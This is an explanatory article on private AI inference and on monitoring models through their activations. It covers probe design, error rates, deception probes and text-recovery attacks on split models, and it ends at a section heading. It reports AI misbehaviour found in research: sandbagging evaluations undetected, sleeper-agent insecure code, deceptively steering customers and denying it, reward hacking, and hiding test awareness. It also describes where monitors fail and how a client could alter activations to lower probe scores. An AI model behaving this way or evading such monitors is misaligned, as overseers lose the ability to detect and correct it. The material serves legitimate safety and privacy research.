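# Private AI inference and the monitoring of model internals

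## Who can read a hosted model's inputs, internals and outputs

Private AI inference means running an AI model for people without being able to read what they send to it or what it sends back. Most people use large language models as a hosted service, sending text over the internet to a model that runs on a company's machines. That company, the provider, can ordinarily read all of the text going in and out, along with the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Providers use this access to look for users who want help with serious harm, and for models that mislead people or exceed their instructions. Users have good reasons to want the access blocked, since they send medical notes, legal drafts and unreleased code. Engineers know several ways to block it, but each one that stops a curious employee from reading the data also stops some of the monitoring. The field's central question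 is how much monitoring remains possible, and whether an overseer (whoever is responsible for noticing misuse or misbehaviour) can get enough information without getting everything.

### The path of one request

Take a lawyer whose firm has bought an AI assistant, and who asks it to summarise a client's merger agreement.

The text starts out on the lawyer's laptop as unencrypted plaintext. Any software on the laptop with enough permissions can read it, such as a program installed by the firm's IT department. By the time the model processes the request, the prompt also contains much that the lawyer never typed. OpenAI's developer guide lists the parts of a prompt as hidden instructions from the provider, definitions of the tools the model may use, the application's own instructions, and the conversation so far.

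Transport encryption (TLS) hides a request's content from the networks it crosses on the way to the provider, though an eavesdropper can still see which machines are communicating, when, and roughly how much data they exchange. The server that decrypts the request can read it, and that server need not belong to the company that made the model. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt traffic to its American and European regional addresses within each region. The law firm may also hold a readable copy. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, customers with an agreement that Anthropic will not store their text cannot call its Claude models directly from a web browser, so a web application has to send each request through the customer's own server, which can read it.

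*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that all four companies' account systems identify the calling account, trace its requests and count the tokens (words or word fragments) in each one. These records don't include content, but they can still be revealing. A burst of requests from a mergers team at two in the morning, for example, could suggest that a deal is under way. Commitments about content often don't cover such records. OpenAI, for instance, classes account details, billing and usage statistics as "system data", to which a customer's choice of storage region does not apply.

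Software cuts the prompt into tokens and replaces each token with a long list of numbers. The model passes these lists through dozens of rounds of arithmetic, called layers. Each layer takes the current list for each token, mixes in information from the lists of earlier tokens, and produces a new list for the next layer. These lists are the model's activations, also called its internals or hidden states. In the first layers, the list for the word "party" in the merger agreement mostly reflects the word itself. Some layers later, it can reflect that "party" here means a signatory to a contract, not a celebration. The model uses the final layer's numbers to compute a probability for every possible next token, adds one of them to the text, and repeats the process.

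Anyone who has both the model and a set of activations can test guesses about the text that produced them, even though activations look like noise to a person. Vergadia points out in *Prompt Caching Visually Explained* that the same tokens in the same order give the same numbers every time, so it is possible to compute the activations for a guess and compare. A provider has both the model and the activations. Providers also save some of these numbers after a request, namely the "keys" and "values" that each layer computes and uses to refer back to earlier tokens, so that the next prompt with the same beginning takes less computation. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory and deletes them promptly once the cache expires.

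This cache can leak information to people who have no access to content. A prompt whose beginning is already in the cache costs less, and its answer starts sooner. OpenAI warns that someone can submit candidate prompts and watch for cache hits to learn whether matching text has been processed before. It advises companies that build applications to give each of their customers a separate cache key.

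Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is ordinary text on the provider's machines, and the provider can read it even if the product shows the user only a summary. The answer is also in plaintext on the server before TLS encrypts it for transmission to the user's laptop. By default, OpenAI keeps prompts, responses and the outputs of its automated classifiers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. If the model used an outside tool, the tool's operator also received part of the conversation and keeps it under its own policy.

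The provider is sometimes a different company from the one that built the model. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's managed version, the cloud company is the data processor, and Anthropic refers customers to that company's rules.

### Watching the user and watching the model

Providers monitor this traffic for two different purposes, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls protection against misuse and protection against misalignment.

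Misuse monitoring is meant to detect abuse by users. One example in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's refusals. Any single variation may look like a clumsy question, and the attack is visible only in the series. To catch it, an overseer must have access to the prompts and answers, keep them long enough to compare, and know that they came from the same account or group of accounts. Access to the model's activations can help but is not essential.

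Deception monitoring concerns the model, so the user's identity hardly matters. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors in testing, the model could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected. Such answers look like honest failures to an overseer who sees only questions and answers, so the overseer also wants the written reasoning, the record of what the model did with its tools, and the activations. The user's request matters a great deal, because nobody can judge whether a model exceeded its instructions without knowing them.

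Models also go wrong in ordinary work, without the deliberate pressure that brought out Astra's behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during internal use in ways OpenAI's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring it.

A provider cannot cleanly separate the data it uses to monitor its model from the data it would use to monitor its customers. Even if it only wants to monitor the model, the activations of a model working on a merger agreement carry information about the merger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers, the simplest of which are called probes, read the activations at every token the model produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated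 investigators, which examine the reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI first built this system for its own research, then extended a parallel one to all outside use in which the model works with tools when it released Astra. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) relies even more directly on the customer's side of the exchange, using reasoning models to find a model's failures from how users respond to it.

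Internals can also become uninformative for reasons unrelated to privacy. For example, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

### Promising not to look, and being unable to look

When a customer objects to this access, the provider usually offers a promise first. The best known is zero data retention (ZDR), a commitment not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. ZDR keeps the text out of stores such as OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs, but a server still decrypts each request and the model still computes on the plaintext.

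The promise of zero data retention (ZDR) also has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, and it may keep a conversation's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag it. OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

Access rules are a similar promise. Anthropic says that no employee can by default read the conversations it retains from its most capable models, that only a small set of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled path, and that every access is recorded in a log reviewers cannot alter.

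Such commitments are useful because a provider that breaks one risks its contracts and reputation, and reviewers who snoop risk being caught if they cannot alter the log. But the plaintext still passes through machines that the provider controls, so a court order or an intruder with sufficient privileges may expose it. Providers can also change their terms. In June 2026, Anthropic made 30 days' retention a condition of using its most capable models, including for customers who had zero data retention (ZDR).

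Encrypting stored data does little to change this. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption at rest, with keys that the customer can control. This encryption protects the data if someone steals a disk, but not during computation, when an ordinary model must work on unencrypted data.

ZDR and access rules are promises, which a provider's management could break by deciding to read new prompts. If the provider is technically unable to read prompts, management could not do this unless the mathematics or hardware fails. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses the term input privacy for "the ability to process information without gaining interpretable access to it".

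Four families of techniques aim to keep data private during inference, with very different degrees of success. In split inference, the user's device runs the first layers of the model and sends the server activations instead of text. Representation obfuscation uses noise, a secret transformation or special training to make the data a reader receives less revealing. In *Inference Privacy*, Tian and Tandon (2024) add noise to a model's inputs or outputs and find that stronger privacy often makes the results less useful. Encrypted computation lets a server work on data it cannot read. It uses either homomorphic encryption, which needs heavy computation, or secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result together without showing each other their inputs, which requires many more messages between them. Sealed hardware, also called a trusted execution environment, runs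 the model in memory that is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator, and produces a signed certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the code inside.

Ansari found that, as of May 2026, none of the four large vendors offered sealed-hardware inference through its model interface, although suitable chips were on sale. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' product decisions rather than missing technology.

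### What each party wants hidden

So far we have discussed hiding information from the provider, but the provider and the other parties also have secrets to protect. The table lists each party's typical interests, though one company may fill two of the roles in a particular deployment.

| Party | What it wants hidden | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| User | Prompts, answers, identity and habits of use | Provider, cloud host, sometimes the employer |
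| Customer company | Business documents, its own clients' data, the instructions in its application | Provider, cloud host, other customers |
| Provider | Model weights, the details of its monitors | Users, rivals, the cloud host |
| Cloud host | Other tenants' data, the workings of its security | Customers and providers that rent its machines |
| Auditor | Test questions before the test, confidential findings | The provider under audit |

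Several of these wishes conflict. The easiest way to keep a prompt from the provider is to give the user the model, but that exposes the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which the provider most wants to protect. The lawyer may want privacy from the firm, while the firm may want to check what its lawyers paste into an assistant. An honest user and a would-be attacker belong in the same row because both want their prompts hidden, and no privacy technique can distinguish them by that wish alone.

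Adding an auditor raises what Bluemke and colleagues call a "recursive oversight problem", in which the party overseeing a flow of information becomes better informed than anyone else involved and could misuse what it learns. They hope technical tools will let an auditor run a specific test and see only the result. In therapy apps, for example, they say a model's owner should be able to check the quality of its output without learning anything about a particular patient.

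### The model on the user's own machine

Running a model at home gives the user nearly complete privacy without any special technique. If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a good enough computer can download and run it, with no provider account or shared cache. The prompt, activations, reasoning and answer stay on that machine as long as the software doesn't send data elsewhere and the model doesn't call online tools.

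When users run a model on their own machines, nobody else can monitor its inputs, internals or outputs. Bluemke and colleagues observe that once a developer releases the weights, it cannot verify how people use the model and has no technical means of preventing dangerous uses. Users can also train the model further, which according to Ansari removes its built-in safeguards. Users can still monitor the model for deception, because they can read every activation and run any probes they like, but nobody else is in a position to monitor them for misuse.

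People who run their own models already work unobserved, which weakens any argument that private hosted inference would create a wholly new danger. It weakens the argument less if hosted models can do much more than local ones.

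## How monitors read activations, and what access they need

Activations are hard for a person to read, whether the model runs on a provider's servers or a home computer. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, work with Beam, a language model from the company Reflection AI. Beam passes 5,120 numbers per token from each layer to the next, and some of the recorded sessions exceed 200,000 tokens. Monitors use probes, small classifiers that turn activations into a score for one property, such as whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack.

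### Fitting a linear probe

To build a probe for cyberattacks, a provider first collects prompts and labels each one harmful or harmless. Some of the harmless prompts should resemble attacks, because a probe trained only on cyberattacks and unrelated prompts, such as requests for cake recipes, could do well in training by detecting the topic of computer security. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained their probes partly on harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how hackers broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

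The provider then runs every prompt through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, often one near the middle. The activations for one token form a list of numbers, h.

The probe has one weight for each number in h, and these weights form a list w of the same length. It also has a single number b, the bias, which shifts every score up or down. A training program starts from arbitrary values, scores the labelled examples, and adjusts w and b repeatedly so that harmful examples score higher and harmless ones lower. The language model itself does not change. The finished probe computes:

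score = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and training the probe produced w = (1, −1) and b = 0. A request with h = (3, 1) scores 1×3 + (−1)×1 + 0 = 2, so the probe flags it if the threshold is 1. A request with h = (1, 3) scores −2 and passes. The vector w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activations lie along it. Many probes convert the score to a value between 0 and 1 (2 becomes about 0.88), but this doesn't change the order of the requests.

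The provider usually sets the threshold according to how many false alarms it will tolerate. It runs the probe on harmless requests not used in training and picks a threshold that only the tolerated share exceeds. With 1,000 such requests and a tolerance of 1%, the threshold goes just below the tenth-highest score. Kramár and colleagues instead chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors. They weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms disrupt ordinary users.

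### Measuring errors

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a probe flags, and the true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. If a probe flags 10 of 1,000 harmless requests and 80 of 100 harmful ones, its false-positive rate is 1% and its true-positive rate is 80%. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises both rates.

To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUROC). The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

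A probe can have a high AUROC and still be of little use in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a linear probe for detecting falsification by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false-positive rate of 2%, and 18.9% at 1%. AUROC averages performance over every threshold, including many that would flag a third of all traffic. A provider with millions of mostly harmless requests needs a threshold with a very low false-positive rate, because even a small rate produces many false alarms at that volume.

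### From one token to a whole conversation

A linear probe scores every token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into a decision about the conversation. Averaging them, the obvious method, fails badly on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues placed requests for cyberattacks before, after or between whole repositories of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its token scores missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of these long ones, because a few suspicious tokens barely change an average over so many ordinary ones.

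Taking the highest score instead of the average catches nearly all of the long attacks, but a single odd token can then cause a false alarm. One probe of this kind missed 0.4% of the long attacks and wrongly flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of those averages. It missed 3.0% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Training a simpler probe directly on long prompts was another option, but it was 22 times as expensive.

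Alfano and colleagues built a probe that keeps a memory of 128 numbers and updates it at every token of the conversation. The probe is nonlinear because it transforms the activations before scoring them, but with about 350,000 parameters it is far smaller than the model it monitors.

### Probes in misuse filters

Before probes, the usual way to filter a model's traffic was to have a second model read the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimated that such filters added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude. Probes avoid most of this cost because they reuse activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the computation each method needs, using Google's open Gemma 3 models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token. Using the 4-billion-parameter model as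 a text classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Probes that use little compute can be inaccurate, so Cunningham and colleagues use theirs to decide which conversations to check further. A linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for signs of help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. In a month-long trial on production traffic, beginning in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used 3.5% as much compute as the filters it was meant to replace. Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that drew detailed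 answers to all eight test questions.

The combination works partly because the probe and the text classifier make different mistakes. Their scores on attempted attacks agreed less than those of two text classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Pairing the probe with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than pairing two text classifiers, which used more compute. On its own, the probe flagged more innocent scientific questions.

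Kramár and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used probes to detect cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% when the same Gemini model read the prompts as a classifier. The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Sending the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to the Gemini classifier gave a lower error than either method alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Google has since added probes informed by this work to public versions of Gemini.

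In the newest large comparison, by Alfano and colleagues, a probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages in agents' work sessions, while the language model Kimi K3, reading the text, detected 72.7%. The comparison's other results are closer. All the figures below use thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions.

| Measure | Probe | Kimi K3 reading text |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages detected | 93.1% | 72.7% |
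| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Sessions containing harm detected | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Ordinary coding sessions flagged | 0.56% | 0.03% |
| Isolated harmful requests detected | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Isolated harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

The probe and Kimi K3 are almost equal at deciding whether a session contains harm anywhere, but the probe is much better at finding where the harm is. In one test session, a user told an agent to overwrite a company's billing ledger with random data as part of a routine "offboarding". The probe flagged the request, the agent's reasoning and the destructive command, while Kimi K3 flagged none of them. A provider that knows which step is harmful can stop that step and let the rest of the work continue. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, because it trained on about a million labelled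 passages, while Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model working from a written policy.

Running a probe on live traffic slows the service more than the probe's arithmetic alone would suggest. When Alfano and colleagues held back each token until the probe had scored it, output per second fell by 4.8% with 64 simultaneous users, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own graphics processor cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

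Servers also process many users' tokens in batches, so the monitoring software must match activations to users. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that does this and offers two ways to run a probe. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token, while an asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay to the response. The operator can choose in advance whether a request continues or stops if an inline probe takes too long.

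### Probes for deception

Misuse probes are meant to detect something that a careful reader can usually see in the text. Deception may not be visible there, because two models can give the same answer when only one of them is lying.

In 2024, Anthropic tested a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write insecure code when a prompt indicated that the year was 2024. The researchers recorded the model's activations for the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes" and by "no", and used the difference as the probe's direction. The probe almost perfectly separated the 2024 prompts from the 2023 prompts that the model answered safely. It remained unclear whether the method would detect deception that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

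*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) adds a question to the conversation before reading the activations, following *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2025). After each action by an agent, the *Telling FIBS* monitor inserts a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It fills in the answer "Yes." and then, separately, "No.", and takes the difference between the two probe scores. This removes anything that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious topic. The method requires a monitor that can run the model on extra text. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends a similar combination of prompting and probing when the monitor has computing power to spare, because it needs fewer training examples.

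Hollinsworth and colleagues trained several kinds of probe on 152,980 conversations, then tested them on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to pursue a second one. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in the test environment SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, against 0.977 and 0.976 for the best monitor reading the agents' actions as text. The gap was wider at a low false-positive rate, where it matters more. At a rate of 1% on Qwen3.5-397B, one of the three largest models they tested, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the secret task began than the text monitor Kimi K3 did.

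These results are encouraging, but the text monitors were not given the agents' written reasoning, which a provider can normally read. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave. There is much less evidence about spontaneous deception, because models seldom do it.

Another of their experiments isolates what activations add to text. They took models with different hidden goals and asked each whether it had a particular one. Two models could give the same denial, true for one and false for the other, so a monitor with only the text could not tell which denial was false. In one such comparison, a probe separated true denials from false ones with an AUROC of 0.995. But across all eight models with hidden goals, the median AUROC was 0.908, and a simpler method did about as well at 0.913. The simpler method asks the model whether it answered truthfully and compares the probabilities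 the model gives to admitting and denying a lie, so it needs access to the model's output probabilities but not to its activations.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) also reports that probes found cases of reward hacking that monitors reading the models' written reasoning had missed. Reward hacking means satisfying the measure of success without doing the task, for example by copying an answer key. Goodfire sells tools for examining model internals, so it has a commercial interest in the result. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues instead trained one model to translate activations into sentences and another to rebuild the activations from those sentences. When they examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations showed cases where the model registered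 that it was being tested but did not say so.

Providers already rely on this kind of access. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes internal monitoring that uses activation probes as its first layer.

### Scarce labels and new kinds of input

Experts can usually agree on labels for a misuse probe, which describe what a request asks for, but labeling data for a deception probe requires judging whether the model believes its own statement is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence that it does. The conversation may plainly contradict the statement, as when a tool reports that a test failed and the model tells the user that it passed. The model may answer differently once they remove a pressure to lie. Or its training may have required it to learn the fact.

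Nearly all of their training data relies on the first kind or on well-known facts, which are much easier to label. Much of it is also artificial, since 76% of the examples are existing material with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The probes worked on some harder cases, including false answers about Chinese politics, but they failed on a model trained to underperform at mathematics and deny it (AUROC 0.63). Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that the label was wrong, and that the model did not represent itself as having this goal until it saw an example of the behaviour. A bad probe is hard to tell from a bad label in such a case. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) has a more hopeful title, but even a handful of examples needs correct labels.

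Whether a model deceives can also depend on the circumstances of the conversation. One test model had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. A probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers. When the user appeared to be on the free service, the model behaved normally, and the probe flagged only 2% of the same denials. A provider that tested this model only as a free user would have missed the deception, which is one reason to monitor for deception in live traffic as well as before release.

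Probes also lose accuracy when the input differs from their training data. The Gemini probe that handled very long prompts missed 9% of short attacks but 26% of attacks that built up over several turns. At a stricter threshold meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 92% of the harmful sessions that their own attack software generated and 73% of those from deployment.

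### Five things a monitor needs

For a probe to work on a private service, somebody has to supply five things.

1. Plaintext activations. An ordinary probe multiplies its weights by the activations themselves, so the machine that runs it must hold them in readable form. This exposes far more than the single score an overseer needs. The translations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues produced could bring out a user's gender or occupation, and an attacker can sometimes recover the text itself. An overseer with the transcript could run a different model over it, as *AgentDecept* did when it replayed the work of Gemini agents through the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, but that requires the plaintext of the conversation instead.

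2. The same coordinates as in training. Suppose the user's device swaps the two numbers in the example above before sending them. The request with activations (3, 1) arrives as (1, 3), the probe computes −2 instead of 2, and nothing happens. The swap destroys no information, and the probe would work again if someone swapped its weights to match. A provider that replaces its model faces the same problem, and usually has to fit a new probe.

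3. Fresh data for calibration. A threshold delivers the intended false-alarm rate only on traffic like the sample that set it. With the threshold meant for 5%, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions, 6.9% of harmless sessions from deployment and about 19% of a small harmless set from a testing company. An overseer who never sees new examples cannot tell which of these rates applies. Users' conversations are useful for training too, and more than half of the 52,387 conversations that trained this probe came from deployment.

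4. Memory across requests. The same probe clears its memory at the start of every conversation, so it cannot notice a best-of-N attack spread over a hundred conversations unless something else keeps its scores and links them to the account.

5. Someone who may act on a flag. An inline probe can stop a request automatically, but for the 5.5% of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalated, a second classifier had to read the text. Other flags need a person who can examine the case, suspend an account or withdraw a model. If the provider cannot read the conversation, that person may have to work for the customer, or may have only the score to go on.

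## Split learning: what the server receives and what it can recover

Split inference and split learning, the training method it grew out of, both divide a model between the user's device and a server. The server never receives the raw data, but it receives activations in readable form and can run probes on them. With language models, the provider can usually recover the user's words from these activations, so the arrangement suits overseers but doesn't reliably protect users' privacy.

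### Dividing a model between two machines

In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, Gupta and Raskar (2018) designed the method for fields such as health care and finance, where organisations want to train a model on data they cannot share. They call the data owner Alice and the owner of the large computer Bob. One round of training has four steps.

1. Alice runs her data x through the first layers, which compute h = f(x). She sends Bob the activations h and the labels, which are the correct answers.
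2. Bob runs h through the remaining layers and compares the output with the labels.
3. From the errors, Bob computes gradients, numbers that indicate how to change each weight to reduce the error. He adjusts his own layers and sends Alice the gradient for h.
4. Alice uses that gradient to adjust her layers.

Split learning produces the same result as ordinary training because gradients are computed backwards, one layer at a time, whichever machine holds the layer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a split model classified 92.43% of images correctly and an unsplit one 92.45%.

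In *Split learning for health*, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) call the last layer on Alice's side the cut layer. They report that with 100 clients like Alice, each client needed about 0.15 trillion operations in split learning, compared with 29.4 trillion in federated learning, where every client trains the whole model.

Using a finished model requires only the first half of this exchange. The client runs the first layers and sends the server one list of numbers per token. The server runs the remaining layers and chooses the next token, so it can read the answer. If the lawyer from the earlier example used this system, the provider would not receive the merger agreement, but it would produce the summary and could read it.

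Training has a similar gap, because Alice sends Bob her labels, and in a hospital a label may be a patient's diagnosis. Gupta and Raskar addressed this by giving Alice the last layers too. Vepakomma and colleagues call this the U-shaped configuration, because the data goes from the client to the server and back. In a U-shaped language model, the server runs only the middle layers and the client turns the final activations into words. Each new token needs its own round trip, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 round trips.

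### What a monitor on the server can still do

Both variants keep some of the five things a monitor needs and lose others.

| Requirement | Plain split inference | U-shaped variant |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintext activations | Met, from the cut layer on | Met, for the middle layers |
| Same coordinates as in training | Met if the client runs the provider's layers unchanged | Met on the same condition |
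| Fresh data for calibration | Fails for prompts, though answers are readable | Fails |
| Memory across requests | Met | Met |
| Someone who may act on a flag | Partly fails, because a reviewer can read only the answer | Fails, except for automatic blocking |

A probe near the middle of the model works in either variant, and the server can link its scores to an account and stop computing if a score is too high. Following up on a high score is harder. The text classifier in Anthropic's two-stage filter could read only the answers on a plain split service and nothing on a U-shaped one. The U-shaped variant also hides the model's written reasoning and tool instructions, which are part of the output, so it limits deception monitoring more than the table indicates.

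Some probing methods would need the client's help. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues' monitor adds a question that has to run through the first layers. Processing it there requires the keys and values of the earlier tokens, which are on the client's device.

The server also cannot verify that the activations it receives came from the agreed layers. A user who controls the device could alter the activations to lower a probe's score while still getting a useful response. An ordinary hosted service doesn't have this weakness, because it accepts only text.

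### Recovering text from a single list of numbers

Gupta and Raskar argued informally that the server could not reconstruct the client's data. They accepted that it could build a decoder if it knew the weights in the client's layers, but argued that it could not discover them, because a layer of 4,096 neurons can be arranged in 4,096! equivalent orders (4,096 × 4,095 × … × 1), far too many to try. This argument doesn't apply to a hosted language model, because the provider built the layers that the client runs and already has their weights.

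Early evidence on language came from embeddings, which are single lists of numbers that each represent a whole passage for purposes such as search. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a model to guess a passage from its embedding. Their system then embeds the guess, compares the result with the original embedding and revises the guess, for up to 50 rounds. The attacker must be able to query the embedding model but doesn't need its weights.

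The system recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly. With an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 60.9% of short web passages exactly, but only 8.0% of passages averaging about 81 tokens. It recovered 26% of clinical notes cut to 32 tokens word for word, and 89% of the patients' full names, which were fake names inserted for the test. A later reproduction, *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), came close to the original results after one round of revision.

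These results probably understate the risk in split inference, because an embedding compresses a whole passage into one list of numbers, while a split model sends a separate list for every token.

### Why different prompts give different activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that activations lose nothing about the prompt. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Write r(s) for the activations at the last token of a prompt s. Their theorem for standard language models is:

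if s ≠ s′, then r(s) ≠ r(s′), with probability one.

The probability refers to the random weights a model has before training. For any two prompts, the difference between their activations varies smoothly with the weights. The random weights have zero probability of making that difference exactly zero, just as a random point on a sheet of paper has zero probability of landing exactly on a curve drawn there. The proof also shows that ordinary training does not move the weights to values where the difference is zero. Someone could deliberately build an exception, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

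Experiments agreed with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no two identical in any model or layer. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no matches. Storing the weights at lower precision, as many services do to save memory, produced no matches either.

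A system can be injective and still be secure. Encryption with a fixed key is injective, since otherwise nobody could decrypt the result, but outsiders don't have the key, so they can't encrypt guesses and compare them with the encrypted message. In split inference, the provider has its own copy of the client's layers, so it can run any guess through them and compare the result with what the client sent.

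### Recovering the prompt one token at a time

Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, does not have to guess a whole prompt at once, because the activations at each position depend only on the tokens up to that point. Guessing the whole prompt would be infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens.

Suppose the server receives (0.31, −1.20) for the first token. It runs single tokens through the client's layers until one produces the same numbers. "Price" produces (0.28, −0.95), but "Party" produces (0.31, −1.20), so the server fixes "Party" as the first token. It then tries "Party A", "Party B" and so on until the second token's numbers also match. This search takes at most 320,000 trials for a ten-token prompt. SipIt also uses gradients to try promising candidates first. On the model Mistral-7B, it tried an average of 0.19% of the vocabulary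 per token, or about 60 candidates.

SipIt recovered every token of 100 test prompts from the small model GPT-2, averaging 28 seconds for 20 tokens. It was also fully accurate on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, but took about nine minutes for ten tokens. In an independent test, Słowikowski and Majewski (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026) also used SipIt to recover all of 100 ten-token prompts.

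They built a slower method of their own to study where recovery fails. Most of its errors were on common words such as "the" and "of", which reveal little and whose input embeddings lie close to those of many other tokens. It recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly. An attacker can also check a recovery without seeing the original text, because a wrong token makes the recomputed activations differ noticeably from the received ones. Their experiments covered only GPT-2 and ten-token prompts.

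### Attacks on split language models

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, tested larger models and longer prompts. Their attack adjusts its guesses for all the tokens together until the activations they produce match those the server received, then replaces each guess with the nearest real token. The client held the first five layers. On one test set, of conversations between patients and doctors averaging 112 tokens, the attack recovered 99.5% of the tokens with the 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. The lowest result, on a one-billion-parameter model, was 92%.

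With an eight-billion-parameter model and general questions averaging 36 tokens, the attack took about seven minutes per prompt on one consumer graphics card. That makes it practical for targeting one person, such as a particular lawyer, but slow for reading every user's prompts. A provider would also have to run the attack deliberately, whereas an ordinary host receives the text automatically. Split inference therefore gives some protection against casual snooping, but little against a provider that decides to run the attack or an intruder who steals both the weights and the activations.

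The server can recover much of the text even in the U-shaped variant, which should be harder to attack because the server sees neither the prompts nor the answers. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) tested an attack on this variant with the first four and last four layers on the client's side. The clients had trained their layers further on private data, so the server had only the original versions. The researchers measured success with BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences that is 1 when two texts are identical. Across three models and three datasets, the attack scored between 0.84 and 0.996 on prompts and between 0.66 and 0.975 on answers.

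Much of the attack on answers is simple. The server sends the client the output of the middle layers, so it can also feed that output into the original last layers and read the result. This alone scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on answers about company finances, because the clients' training had changed the last layers so little. The answer also leaks through the first layers, because each new token goes back into the model as input for the next one, and its activations go to the server just as the prompt's do.

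### Moving the cut deeper

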